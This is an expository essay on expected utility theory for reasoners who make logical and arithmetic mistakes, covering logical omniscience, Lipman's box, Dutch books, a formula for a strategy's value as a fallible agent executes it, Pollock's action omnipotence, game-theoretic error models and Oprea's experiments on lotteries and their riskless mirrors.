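# Expected utility for reasoners who make logical and arithmetic mistakes

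## Logical omniscience in expected utility theory

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. Someone who follows it lists the acts open to her, weights the value of each possible result by how likely she thinks it is, and takes the act with the highest total. Economists often use the theory to describe or predict what people do, while philosophers mostly treat it as a norm for what people should do. This norm assumes that the decision-maker is logically omniscient, which no human being is. A logically omniscient person knows all the logical and mathematical consequences of what she knows. If she knows the axioms of arithmetic, she knows every theorem of arithmetic. If she has read her mortgage contract, she knows without calculating what she will still owe after the 217th payment.

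People make arithmetic mistakes, miss implications and run out of time. They also differ in logical competence, meaning how reliably and how far they draw correct consequences. Two people with the same information and preferences can therefore try to follow the same plan with unequal success. Expected utility theory in its usual form cannot represent this difference because of how it describes a decision.

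### Acts, states and outcomes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of a person planning a long walk who wonders whether to bring an umbrella. Her *acts* are the things she can do, which are to take the umbrella or leave it. The *states* are the things outside her control that affect the result, here rain or no rain. The *outcomes* are the results she may end up with and cares about for their own sake. The *utility* of an outcome is a number that represents how strongly she prefers it, and her *credence* in a state is how strongly she believes in it, as a number from 0 to 1.

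| | Rain (credence 0.6) | No rain (credence 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take umbrella | dry, encumbered (utility 5) | dry, encumbered (utility 5) |
| Leave umbrella | wet (utility 0) | dry, free (utility 10) |

To find the *expected utility* of an act, multiply the utility of its outcome in each state by the credence in that state, and add up the products. Taking the umbrella comes to 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5. Leaving it comes to 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. So she should take it. In general, if f(s) is the outcome of act f in state s, P is her credence and u her utility,

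EU(f) = P(s₁)·u(f(s₁)) + P(s₂)·u(f(s₂)) + … , with one term for every state.

Expected utility depends on more than how the outcomes rank. If we change the utilities to 4 for dry and encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free, the outcomes keep their order, but leaving the umbrella now has a higher expected utility (4.4) than taking it (4). The relative sizes of the gaps between utilities matter, but the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as in the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

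The best-known argument that a person's preferences should reflect probabilities and utilities is the representation theorem that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets it out. Savage treated an act as a function that assigns an outcome to every state. His agent has preferences over all such functions, including ones that nobody could perform, such as the act that yields a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. His axioms require that she can compare any two acts and that her preferences never form a cycle. They also require that if two acts have the same outcome in some states, those states make no difference to which act she prefers (Savage's "Sure Thing Principle"). The remaining axioms are more technical. Savage proved that the preferences of anyone who satisfies all the axioms fit exactly one probability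 function over the states, together with a utility function that is fixed except for its zero and unit. Relative to these functions, she prefers one act to another just when its expected utility is higher. Her credences are derived from her preferences, so if she would rather win a prize on heads than the same prize on tails, she thinks heads is likelier.

The theorem concerns the pattern in the agent's preferences, so she need not multiply anything. But a poor calculator cannot, in general, satisfy the axioms as well as a good one, because of how the theory defines a state.

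### Where omniscience enters

Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, traces the assumption of logical omniscience to the set of states. A state is usually understood as a complete and consistent description of a way the world might be, meaning that it settles every question, including mathematical ones, and contains no contradiction.

Say, loosely, that an agent knows something when it is true in all her states, so that she has credence 1 in it. Suppose she knows the axioms of set theory and the rules of inference. Then any theorem that follows from them is also true in all her states, because a state in which the axioms were true and the theorem false would contain a contradiction, and there is no such state. Since her credences in the states add up to 1, her credence in the theorem is 1. This holds however hard the theorem is, so she has credence 1 in 2 + 2 = 4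 and also in theorems whose proofs nobody has found.

Implications between ordinary factual claims work in the same way. If A entails B, no consistent state makes A true and B false, so every state that adds to her credence in A also adds to her credence in B. She can therefore never be more confident of A than of B.

*Probabilism* is the view that credences should obey the laws of probability, and credences that do so are called *coherent*. In *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, Pettigrew (2020) points out that this demand fits badly with ordinary judgments of rationality. He imagines a first-year logic student who has just learned the method of truth tables and has to check Peirce's law, the formula ((p → q) → p) → p. The formula is a logical truth, so a coherent student would be certain of it before checking it. A real student starts out unsure and grows more confident as each of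 the four rows comes out true, which does not seem irrational.

How much logical omniscience coherence requires depends on the wording of one axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* distinguishes three versions, which give probability 1 only to tautologies of propositional logic, to all logical truths, or to all necessary truths. Even the weakest version is demanding, since the truth table for a formula with thirty letters has more than a billion rows. But it allows an agent to be unsure about a distant digit of a square root. In Savage's theory, as decision theorists ordinarily read his states, the agent must be certain of the digit, because a false claim about it contradicts mathematics and so is true in no state.

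### Lipman's box

Lipman's example uses such a digit. An agent can take either $100 or a box. She can read on a blackboard that the box holds $0 if the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is 1, and $200 otherwise. Lipman stipulates that the digit is not 1, so the box holds $200. The agent does not know this, though she has the information she needs to work it out.

The obvious way to set up her problem is a table like the one for the umbrella.

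| | The digit is 1 | The digit is not 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Take the $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Take the box | $0 | $200 |

She has no reason to favour any of the ten possible digits, so she might give the first column a credence of 0.1. If she values every dollar equally, the box is worth 0.9 × $200 = $180 to her, and she takes it. But she may be more cautious, with utilities of 0, 95 and 100 for $0, $100 and $200. The box then has an expected utility of 90, less than the 95 for the sure $100, so she takes the $100. Either choice looks sensible for someone who has not calculated the digit.

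But the first column describes an inconsistent state. The standard theory excludes it, so the box yields $200 in every remaining state. In Savage's framework an act is just an assignment of outcomes to states, so the box and a sure $200 are the same act under two descriptions. The cautious agent has therefore preferred $100 to $200. Her credences cannot justify this preference, because the theory excludes the possibility she was unsure about and so cannot represent the uncertainty that the example was meant to illustrate.

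Lipman connects this with framing effects, in which people react differently to logically equivalent pieces of information. "The box contains $200" and "the box contains whatever the blackboard rule gives" are equivalent given the mathematics, so an omniscient agent treats them alike, though other agents may not.

A computer can produce the 10,000 digits of a square root needed for the box example almost at once, but the same problem arises when the calculation is infeasible. Manfred (2014), in *Foundations of Probability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers a bet on the last digit of a prime so far along the sequence that any reasoner has to give up the calculation. Large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and credence 0.25 in each seems the only sensible answer. Yet arithmetic determines which digit is correct, and the other three answers are as false as 0 = 1. A coherent agent with consistent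 states has credence 1 in the right digit and 0 in the rest. The reasoner's uncertainty about the digit is *logical uncertainty*, uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows, and the theory excludes it even where no practicable amount of effort could remove it.

### What a missed implication can cost

A defender of the theory can reply that the demand is reasonable because people who fall short of it stand to lose money. The standard argument for this goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926 and uses a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent but together lose her money whatever happens. It assumes that someone with credence q in a claim regards $q as a fair price, for buying or selling, for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. The agent with credence 0.9 that the digit is not 1 will therefore sell a ticket on that claim for 90 cents.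 Since the claim is true in every consistent state, she has to pay out $1 and loses 10 cents.

Failing to see that one factual claim entails another can do the same damage. Let A be the claim that the number in a sealed envelope is a multiple of 91, and B the claim that it is a multiple of 7. Since 91 = 7 × 13, A entails B. The agent thinks 91 is prime, so she misses this. Suppose she has credence 0.5 in each claim and treats them as independent, so that her credence in "A and B" is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. She will then sell a $1 ticket on "not A" for 50 cents and a $1 ticket on "A and B" for 25 cents, taking in 75 cents in total. She sees four possibilities and gives each a credence of 0.25.

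| | Paid on "not A" | Paid on "A and B" | Her net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | $0 | $1 | −$0.25 |
| A false, B true | $1 | $0 | −$0.25 |
| A and B both false | $1 | $0 | −$0.25 |
| A true, B false | $0 | $0 | +$0.75 |

She finds the prices fair because, on these figures, she expects to break even. But the last row describes a number that is a multiple of 91 and not of 7. This is an *impossible state*, a contradictory description that she treats as possible. In every other row she pays out exactly $1, so she loses 25 cents on the pair of tickets she sold for 75 cents. Her loss in dollars equals her credence in the impossible row. More generally, if her credence in "A without B" is e, her two prices add up to 1 − e, and she loses e on every dollar of stake.

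Losing a bet to someone better informed does not make an agent incoherent. Suppose the prices are the same, but A is now the claim that the home team won last night and B the claim that its captain played. The agent again has credence 0.5 in each and treats them as independent. The man who buys her tickets has seen the team sheet and knows that the captain played. He does not know who won, but he collects $1 whether or not the team won and makes 25 cents, as before. Here, however, the team could consistently have won without its captain, and she would then have kept the 75 cents. She loses because that did not happen, which she could not have found out by thinking. In the envelope case, the buyer needs no information about the number, only her prices and the fact that 91 is 7 × 13. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains, the problem in such a case is internal to the agent,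 since one can deduce it from her credences and the way she values bets, whereas the other kind of loss depends on a bookmaker with superior knowledge of the facts.

This also answers the objection that she could refuse to bet, or that a cunning bookmaker is unlikely to come along. On the better reading of the argument, the monetary loss only reveals a fault in her valuations, which exists whether or not anyone exploits it.

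It does not follow that she was irrational. The two cases look the same to her, since in each she gives some credence to a possibility she has not managed to rule out. Whether her loss counts as "sure" depends on who is supposed to foresee it, and no mechanical procedure can decide, for every sentence, whether it is a logical truth. Pettigrew points out that a Dutch book is a loss in every possible world, so the argument depends on which worlds count as possible. It establishes full coherence only if all of them are logically possible. If they include a world where 91 is prime, as they in effect do for her, her tickets no longer lose in every world. Restricting the argument to logically possible worlds therefore already assumes omniscience, so the argument cannot independently establish it.

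An opinion that guarantees a loss can be more reasonable than one that doesn't. Suppose an agent must post odds on a sentence that she knows is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, but she has no idea which. A credence of 0.5 exposes her to a certain loss, while a blind choice of 0 or 1 might happen to be correct and lose her nothing. Yet 0.5 reflects her evidence better. A Dutch book that exploits a missed implication is therefore good evidence that logical errors expose people to losses, but rather weak evidence that everyone who makes them is unreasonable.

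### Savage's doubt

Savage saw this difficulty in his own theory. In remarks from 1967, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* reproduces from a draft, he conceded that some departures from the theory are "inevitable, and some even laudable". His example was a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the theory, she would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. So besides being unable to meet the theory's standard, people would sometimes be foolish to try.

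The obvious repair is to drop the requirement of consistency and let the agent's states include impossible ones. According to Lipman, who credits the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka among others, any model that represents knowledge with states must either have the agent know everything that follows from her knowledge or include contradictory states. The second option is hard to reconcile with Savage's method, which relies on the agent having well-behaved preferences conditional on any event she might learn of. In Lipman's example, an agent faced with three envelopes learns that a holds $10 more than b, that b holds $10 more than c, and that c holds $10 more than a. Which envelope should she want? Once the model includes contradictory states, the method requires sensible preferences in situations of this kind, and Lipman suggests that such problems may lie behind Savage's pessimism.

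Ian Hacking nevertheless offered a reply in 1967, widening the range of possibilities against which to judge an agent's bets. Lipman offered another, which derives the impossible states from the agent's preferences. Savage left open whether the theory could allow for the effort of thinking or whether any attempt to do so would end in paradox. He was "inclined to believe but unable to demonstrate" that it would end in paradox.

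## The expected utility of a strategy as a fallible agent executes it

Hacking's and Lipman's replies to Savage both change what the agent treats as possible. Another approach keeps every state consistent and instead describes what the agent does, including her mistakes. If she is bad at arithmetic, an observer could measure how often she gets sums wrong. The observer could then use those rates to assign a probability to each act she might perform and calculate the expected utility of her way of deciding.

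Suppose an agent can take either £40 or a bet that she can multiply 347 by 29 using only pencil and paper. She wins £100 if she gives the correct answer, 10,063, and loses £200 if she gives any other. She values every pound equally, so her utilities are amounts of money.

### Three expected utilities

A *strategy* is a procedure for getting from the information in a decision problem to an act, including any calculation along the way. "Multiply the numbers and state the result" and "take the £40" are both strategies. The *ideal expected utility* of a strategy is its expected utility if the reasoner carries out every step correctly. Multiplying has an ideal expected utility of £100.

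Standard theory uses the ideal figure. In *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, Rubinstein (1998) sets out the assumptions behind the economist's "rational man", who knows all his options and can rank them. Rubinstein writes, "His ability to calculate is unlimited, and he does not make mistakes." For the rational man, the bet is £60 better than the sure £40.

Now suppose she gets such products wrong a fraction e of the time. She wins £100 with probability 1 − e and loses £200 with probability e, so multiplying is worth 100(1 − e) − 200e = 100 − 300e pounds. This is the strategy's *expected utility as executed*, meaning its expected utility when a reasoner with a given pattern of errors carries it out. It is £70 at an error rate of 0.1 and £10 at an error rate of 0.3. At e = 0.2 it equals the sure £40, so betting is the better choice only for people with lower error rates than that. Rubinstein suggests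 that unequal ability to analyse a situation may account for some of the differences in people's economic success, and he says economic theory has yet to explain this properly.

The *estimated expected utility* of a strategy is the figure the fallible reasoner herself calculates. An agent who gets three multiplications in ten wrong, but thinks she gets only one in ten wrong, values the bet at £70. She would also reach £70 if she knew her error rate but forgot to count the loss from a wrong answer, since 0.7 × £100 = £70. Either way she bets, and is on average £30 worse off than if she had taken the £40.

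| Agent | Ideal | As executed | Estimated | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate 0.1, and she knows it | £100 | £70 | £70 | bets |
| Error rate 0.3, and she knows it | £100 | £10 | £10 | takes the £40 |
| Error rate 0.3, but she believes it is 0.1 | £100 | £10 | £70 | bets |

The agent's estimate of a strategy's expected utility explains her choice. The strategy's expected utility as executed is the utility she gets from it on average, mistakes included. Its ideal expected utility is what a perfect calculator would get from it on average.

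### The general formula

Write σ for a strategy and c for the agent's logical competence. Then

EU(σ, c) = Σₛ P(s) · Σₐ Pr(a | σ, s, c) · U(a, s).

P(s) is the probability of state s, and U(a, s) is the utility of performing act a in that state. The new term, Pr(a | σ, s, c), is the probability that an agent with competence c who sets out to follow σ in state s ends up performing a. The inner sum averages over the acts she might perform in one state, and the outer sum averages over the states. A perfect reasoner who follows a strategy without random steps performs one act in each state with probability 1, so the formula gives the ideal expected utility.

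In the multiplication bet, the acts are the answers she might give. Answering 10,063 has a utility of 100 in every state and any other answer has a utility of −200, so only her overall error rate matters. With other payoffs, it matters which mistakes she makes. If she received £100 less 10p for every unit of error, an answer of 10,064 would earn £99.90, while forgetting to carry the last 1 would give her 9,063 and earn nothing.

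The outer sum matters when her competence varies with the circumstances. Suppose she is equally likely to be in a quiet room, where her error rate is 0.1, or a noisy one, where it is 0.5. Multiplying is worth £70 in the quiet room and −£50 in the noisy one, an average of £10. If she can see the room before she chooses, she can bet when it is quiet and take the £40 when it is noisy. That strategy is worth 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 40 = £55.

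She can use the formula without knowing the product. She can look at her marks on similar sums, find that she gets nine in ten right, and value the bet at £70. She is then uncertain about her own future behaviour, which is an ordinary empirical matter, and she need not give any credence to a world in which 347 × 29 is 9,063.

### Strategies that break the rules of arithmetic

A strategy may include a mathematically wrong step, such as writing 5 whenever the sum 2 + 2 comes up. Although 2 + 2 does not equal 5 in any consistent state, many consistent states contain someone who writes "2 + 2 = 5". Her strategy produces definite acts with definite results, so it has an expected utility like any other.

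Suppose an agent learned her tables wrongly and thinks 9 × 7 is 64, but makes no other mistakes. When she multiplies 347 by 29, she works out 347 × 9 as 3,124 instead of 3,123. She adds 6,940 and states 10,064. She will do this every time, so for her the strategy is worth −£200.

Now suppose the person offering the bet chooses the last digit of the first number at random, so that she faces one of the ten products from 340 × 29 to 349 × 29. Only 347 × 29 requires her to multiply 9 by 7. Her false rule therefore gives her a 0.9 probability of winning and a 0.1 probability of losing. The strategy is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = £70, the same as for someone who makes a random slip on one product in ten.

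Economists' traditional reason for not worrying about such things, as Rubinstein explains it, is that they care about behaviour and not the process behind it, so it is enough that people behave *as if* they were maximising something. A consumer who always spends a fixed fraction of her budget on each of two goods may be following a rule of thumb, but her purchases are the same as if she were maximising a particular utility function.

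This defence works poorly for the multiplication bet. The agent who always states 10,064 wants the £100 and would change her answer at once if someone corrected her times tables, so an economist who describes her as if she strongly liked that number misdescribes what she wants. An agent who makes random mistakes gives different answers to the same question on different days, so no fixed ranking of the answers fits her behaviour. A good description of either agent has to separate what she wants from how well she pursues it, as the formula does with separate terms for utility and competence.

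### Long calculations

The error rate of a calculation depends on the number of steps and the chance of a slip at each step. Suppose she has a 1% chance of slipping at any step, slips are independent, and a single slip makes the answer wrong. The chance that a calculation of n steps is correct is then 0.99ⁿ, and she should bet if this chance is above 0.8. With 22 steps the chance is 0.802, so betting is worth £40.49. With 23 steps it is 0.794 and the bet is worth £38.08, so she should take the £40.

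| Chance of a slip at each step | Longest calculation worth attempting |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4 steps |
| 2% | 11 steps |
| 1% | 22 steps |
| 0.1% | 223 steps |

These limits are somewhat pessimistic, because people notice some of their slips and occasionally one slip cancels another.

Ordinary long multiplication of 347 by 29 takes about fifteen steps, counting each single-digit product, carry and column of the final addition. At a 1% slip rate, it gives the right answer 86% of the time and is worth about £58. She could instead multiply 347 by 30 to get 10,410 and then subtract 347. Counted the same way, this takes eleven steps and is worth about £68.60. The two methods have the same ideal expected utility, since a perfect calculator would get £100 from either, but the shorter one is worth more to her.

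The longer method may be better for somebody else. The shortcut's subtraction requires borrowing twice. If she gets borrowing wrong 5% of the time, the shortcut's value falls to about £47.30, while long multiplication, which involves no borrowing, is still worth £58. So a single number cannot fully describe an agent's competence. The formula has to include which steps she finds hard and how often each strategy uses them.

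### Checking an answer

Checking a calculation can be worth a good deal to someone who makes mistakes. Ideal expected utility gives no reason to check, because it assumes an agent who never makes mistakes, and she earns £100 whether she multiplies once or twice.

An agent with an error rate of 0.3 has an expected gain of £10 if she multiplies once and bets on her answer. Now suppose she multiplies twice, bets if her two answers agree and takes the £40 if they differ. If her mistakes on the two attempts are independent and she never arrives at the same wrong answer twice, she gets both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and wins £100. The other 51% of the time, her answers differ and she takes the £40. This strategy is worth 0.49 × 100 + 0.51 × 40 = £69.40, which is more than either the single calculation or the sure £40, even though she was right to decline the bet when she could calculate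 only once.

Checking is less valuable if wrong answers sometimes coincide. Let r be the chance that she gets the same wrong answer twice. When that happens, she loses £200 instead of taking £40, which leaves her £240 worse off, so the strategy is worth 69.4 − 240r. If her mistakes are independent, r is at most 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. It reaches that maximum if she makes the same error whenever she goes wrong, and checking is then worth £47.80.

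But her mistakes may not be independent. Whatever misled her on the first attempt, such as a badly written 7, may mislead her on the second. Let w be the chance that both attempts go wrong, whether or not the answers match. With her error rate still at 0.3 for each attempt, both are right with probability 0.4 + w, and the value of the strategy becomes 64 + 60w − 240r. If the second attempt always repeats the first answer, then w and r are both 0.3 and the value is £10, the same as without checking. If two wrong answers always match, checking stops being worthwhile once both attempts go wrong more than about 13% of the time.

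Calculating once is worth £70 both to the agent who thinks 9 × 7 is 64 and to the agent who slips at random on one product in ten. Checking raises the value to as much as £88.60 for the agent who slips at random. For the other agent it stays at £70 if she repeats the same method, because she makes the same mistake again. If she instead checks 347 × 29 by multiplying 347 by 30 and subtracting 347, she never has to multiply 9 by 7. She gets 10,063, sees that it differs from her first answer of 10,064, and takes the £40 instead of losing £200.

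### Pollock on action omnipotence

Agents can try and fail at other tasks besides arithmetic. Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, argues that classical decision theory gives sensible advice only under the assumption of *action omnipotence*, that agents can infallibly perform their options. Suppose he would enjoy a film more than staying at home with a book, but can reach the cinema only by bus, and there is an even chance of a bus strike. The possible strike surely matters to his decision. But it doesn't affect the expected value of going to the film, which averages only over the outcomes that might follow if he actually goes. Similarly, the expected value of stating the correct product is £100 for everybody, because it covers only the cases in which the agent states it.

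Practical decision analysts handle the problem by redescribing the option as *trying* to go to the film. Pollock asks whether this or any similar redescription yields acts that never fail. Even simple bodily movements can fail. If someone offers $10 for wiggling the left index finger in ten minutes' time and $100 for wiggling the right one, which is paralysed and may not recover by then, the chance of recovery is relevant to the choice. Evaluating decisions instead of acts does not help either, because decisions have consequences of their own. Pollock's deciding to run for Congress might anger his wife even though she would be excited once he ran, and her anger at the decision is no reason to think that running would be a mistake.

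Treating the options as attempts handles the finger case, since trying to move the right finger is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 0.1. But some things a person cannot even try to do. Someone who has watched a wooden block burn to nothing cannot try to paint it red. Even if the burning was a trick and the block is still there to paint, she cannot try while she believes it is gone. Having no paint, no plan, or no idea which block to paint could also prevent her from trying. And because every decision comes before the act, nobody can be certain that she will still be able to try when the time comes.

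Pollock concludes that no act is infallible and that the measure of an act's value should allow for failure. The measure must include the harm that failed attempts can do. Someone who tries to lever up a boulder, for example, may strain his back without moving it. In the multiplication bet, the expected value of *trying* is 100 − 300e, which includes the £200 loss. Simply multiplying the act's expected value by the chance of succeeding at it would wrongly omit that loss and give 100(1 − e).

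The agent may also be unable to try, and here Pollock has to be careful about money she would get anyway. Suppose she will receive $10 whatever she does. Option A would add another $10, but there is only a 50% chance that she will be able to try it. Option B would add $1 for certain. Halving the total of $20 for A gives $10, less than the $11 for B. But A is clearly better, since on average it adds $5. So he first subtracts what she would get by doing nothing, and only then multiplies by the chance of being able to try:

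expected utility of A = Pr(can try A) × [EV(try A) − EV(do nothing, given that she can try A)].

The last condition matters when being able to try is itself good news. If a man can rotate a $20 note in his hand only by first winning it in a lottery, he is $20 richer whenever he can try. Rotating the note adds nothing to that gain, and the formula correctly gives it a value of zero. Pollock shows that ranking acts by this formula is the same as ranking policies of the form "try A if you can try A" by their ordinary expected value.

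Suppose she must choose now whether to take the multiplication bet, and there is a 20% chance that no pencil and paper will arrive. If she bets and they don't arrive, she gets nothing. Betting is then worth 0.8 × (100 − 300e), and the error rate above which she should take the £40 instead drops from 0.2 to about 0.17.

A defender of classical theory can say that it is mathematics that leaves open what the "acts" are, so examples about buses do not refute it. Pollock accepts this reading, but points out that the theory then needs a second theory to say what the acts are before it can advise anyone. That seems right, and the execution formula can be part of that second theory. It also specifies the act more precisely than "trying" does. Pollock says that one tries to perform a complex act by trying to carry out a plan for it. The agent may have several plans for finding a product, such as using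 long multiplication, taking the shortcut or doing the calculation twice, so trying to state the product has no single expected utility until she chooses one.

Pollock himself later moved from acts to plans. In *Thinking about Acting*, he asks what he should do "given that I am who I am, with all my actual cognitive limitations", and argues that plans are the proper things to evaluate. However, he denies that an agent should simply adopt the plan with the highest expected utility. In *Against Optimality*, he objects that plans differ in scope and interact with other plans the agent has already adopted. A plan for a whole afternoon may have a higher expected utility than a plan for one multiplication without being an alternative to it, and calculating twice may be the best way to handle the bet but make the agent miss her train. He proposes instead that she judge a plan by what it adds to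 her overall "master plan", and keep improving the master plan as she finds better ideas, since real agents cannot search for the best one. The comparisons above avoid the difficulty because all the strategies concern the same bet and nothing else is at stake. In real life, an agent cannot always isolate a problem in this way. Computer scientists face a related question about the best program for a given machine, which they call bounded optimality.

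### Probabilities of outcomes given strategies

Savage's theorem justifies weighing the outcomes of acts by probability. If strategies are the right objects to evaluate, we would want a similar justification for them. This question came up in the discussion of Manfred's LessWrong sequence on logical uncertainty. Manfred had argued that Savage's theorem applies to bets on mathematics because their payoffs depend on mathematical facts. The commenter Wei Dai objected that one has to check the theorem's assumptions in detail before relying on it. In particular, Savage's states must be independent of the agent's acts, and in some problems they are not.

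His example was the absent-minded driver. The LessWrong post *the absent minded driver* gives the version by Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry. A driver comes to an intersection, X, where he can exit for a payoff of 0 or continue to a second intersection, Y. At Y he can exit for a payoff of 4 or continue for a payoff of 1. He cannot tell the intersections apart or remember whether he has already passed one. If he continues with probability p at each, he exits at Y with probability p(1 − p) and drives past both with probability p². His expected payoff is therefore 4p(1 − p) + p², which reaches its maximum of 4/3 at p = 2/3.

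Whether the driver ever reaches Y depends on what he did at X, so "I am at Y" is not the kind of state to which Savage's theorem assigns a probability. Manfred accepted the point and suggested that the theorem might still apply to whole strategies, provided that their outcomes depend only on things outside the agent's control. The driver's starting position and the layout of the road do not depend on his strategy, and once he has fixed p, the chances of the three payoffs follow.

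Evaluating strategies instead of acts also helps in the multiplication bet. Stating 10,063 wins with probability 1 and stating 9,063 loses with probability 1, but these probabilities are no use to someone who does not know which number is right. The strategy "multiply and state the result" wins with probability 1 − e, which she can learn from experience and use.

It is less clear whether Savage's theorem supports this use. In Savage's framework, an act yields exactly one outcome in each state. A strategy that tells the driver to randomise can yield several, and so can the fallible agent's, because she may get the same sum right on one occasion and wrong on another in apparently identical circumstances. One repair is to have each state specify which mistakes she would make, for example that she would get the product right by long multiplication but wrong by the shortcut. Such states are consistent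 and do not depend on the method she chooses, so her strategy becomes a function from states to outcomes.

However, the theorem would then derive the probability of a slip from her preferences. If she is overconfident, that probability might be 0.1 when her real error rate is 0.3. Manfred notes that Savage's result does not determine which probabilities an agent should have, since it allows any consistent ones. With this repair, the theorem therefore supports choosing by estimated expected utility but does not cover expected utility as executed.

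Another repair is to let acts assign each state a set of chances of outcomes instead of a single outcome. Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann generalised Savage's framework this way in 1963, as Pollock mentions. An agent's strategy can then be a 70% chance of £100 and a 30% chance of losing £200. This fits the execution formula better, because it treats her error rate as a fact about her. But the theorem takes the error rate as given, so it cannot explain where the rate comes from.

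Neither repair fully removes the demand for omniscience. To satisfy axioms about preferences between strategies, she would have to rank any two strategies consistently, even when they are equivalent in ways she cannot see without a long calculation. This problem is often milder than the original one, since it may be easier to remember how often a method has worked than to find a particular answer. Wei Dai suggested a different approach to logical uncertainty: try various methods and see what works. The execution formula is useful for that too, because it applies to any method whose results one can observe, whatever axioms the method breaks.

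### Two models of error from game theory

The formula does not specify the pattern of mistakes. Game theorists have had to be more specific, because the best move in a game may depend on how often other players make mistakes.

Reinhard Selten proposed the *trembling hand* in 1975. He assumed that whenever a player has to move, she has a small chance of making any of the available moves by mistake, and that mistakes at different points are independent. He then asked which equilibria survive as the chances of error shrink towards zero. Suppose two people each press a green or a red button, and each wins £10 if both press green but nothing otherwise. If both intend to press red, neither can gain by changing her mind alone, so this is an equilibrium. But if each has a tiny chance of pressing green by accident, the other would win a little on average by intending green rather than red, so the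 equilibrium with two reds does not survive.

Selten's trembles need not depend on how difficult a move is or how much a mistake lowers the player's payoff. His test also considers what happens as the probability of error goes to zero, and in that limit the value of the multiplication bet goes back to £100. The trembling hand therefore helps work out what perfect reasoners would do, but it is of little help in valuing a strategy for someone who gets three products in ten wrong.

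In the *quantal response* model, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, each player chooses as if she saw the expected payoff of every option with random noise added. She still makes mistakes, but the more expected payoff a mistake loses, the less often she makes it. Players also allow correctly for one another's mistakes. In the most common version, the probability of choosing option a is proportional to exp(λ · EU(a)), where λ measures the player's precision. At λ = 0 she chooses every option with equal probability, and as λ grows she comes closer to always choosing the best option.

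With λ = 0.1 per pound, an agent choosing between the bet and the £40 takes the bet about 95% of the time if it is worth £70 to her, and about 57% of the time if it is worth only £43. These results are plausible, since people do seem more likely to choose wrongly when two options are close in value.

The model works badly for the arithmetic itself. Suppose her options are the 90,000 five-digit numbers she might state, and set λ so that she picks the right one nine times in ten. All the wrong numbers have the same payoff, so the model makes them equally likely, and 73,518 is as likely a mistake as 10,064. If the stakes double and λ stays the same, her error rate drops from one in ten to about one in seven million. Higher stakes may well make her more careful, but they cannot give her knowledge she lacks, such as that 9 × 7 is 63.

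The assumption also affects how much she should trust a second calculation. If her wrong answers are spread evenly over tens of thousands of numbers, as in this version of quantal response, two independent attempts almost never produce the same wrong answer, so an answer they agree on is almost certainly right. But if her mistakes come from a false belief about the nine times table, two attempts by the same method always agree, even when they are wrong. Someone who knew only that she gets one product in ten wrong could not tell which kind of agent she was or how useful checking would be to her.

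## Measured effects of calculation and inference errors on choice

If an agent turns down the multiplication bet, her choice alone doesn't show whether she dislikes risk or miscalculated what the bet is worth. Economists have tried to separate the two with tasks in which one option is best for anyone who wants more money, so that any other choice is a mistake. They have also presented the same problem in two ways that a perfect reasoner would treat alike, and compared the mistakes people made in each. The results can supply error probabilities for the execution formula. They are also evidence about whether mistakes scatter randomly around the right answer or systematically push most people in the same direction.

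### Lotteries without the risk

*Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) compared how people value lotteries with how they value riskless sums that are described like lotteries. For example, 10 of 100 boxes might contain $25 each and the rest nothing. The lottery pays the subject the contents of one box opened at random. The lottery's *deterministic mirror*, as Oprea calls it, pays the total in all the boxes divided by 100, which is $2.50 for certain. The subject's attitude to risk may make the lottery worth more or less than $2.50 to her, but the mirror is worth $2.50 to anybody, so someone who chooses it over a sure $4 loses $1.50.

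Oprea chose lotteries that usually produce the *fourfold pattern*, a well-known set of departures from average payouts.

| | 10% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Winning $25 | people value it above $2.50 | people value it below $22.50 |
| Losing $25 | people would pay more than $2.50 to avoid it | people would pay less than $22.50 to avoid it |

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979, accounts for this pattern by assuming that people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. It also assumes *loss aversion*, a tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, which would explain why many people refuse an even chance of winning $14 or losing $10. If probability weighting and loss aversion are tastes about risk, they should disappear in the mirrors. For example, the mirror of the $14 or $10 bet pays half of $14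 − $10, or $2, for certain, so it carries no possible loss.

The main experiment had 184 subjects from the online platform Prolific. Each valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors, with the order of the two sets chosen at random. For most tasks, subjects compared the boxes with a list of sure amounts that rose by $1 per row, and the row where they switched gave their valuation.

The anomalies appeared in the mirrors too. On average, the fourfold pattern was 97% as strong there as in the lotteries, and loss aversion was 80% as strong. Subjects who showed these patterns more strongly in lotteries also tended to show them more strongly in mirrors, with a correlation of 0.62. A theory based purely on risk preferences predicts the patterns in lotteries but not in mirrors, and only 14% of subjects fit that prediction. Oprea concluded that much of what looks like a risk preference is a mistake people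 make when an option is hard to value.

Mistakes in multiplication do not seem to be the main cause. In another treatment, Oprea used four boxes instead of 100 and sometimes $20 instead of $25, so that a subject might only have to average three $20 boxes and one empty box. The results barely changed. He suggests that people first decide whether to work out a value carefully or settle for a rough impression, and that many choose the rough impression. If so, their errors come more from the strategy they choose than from slips in carrying it out.

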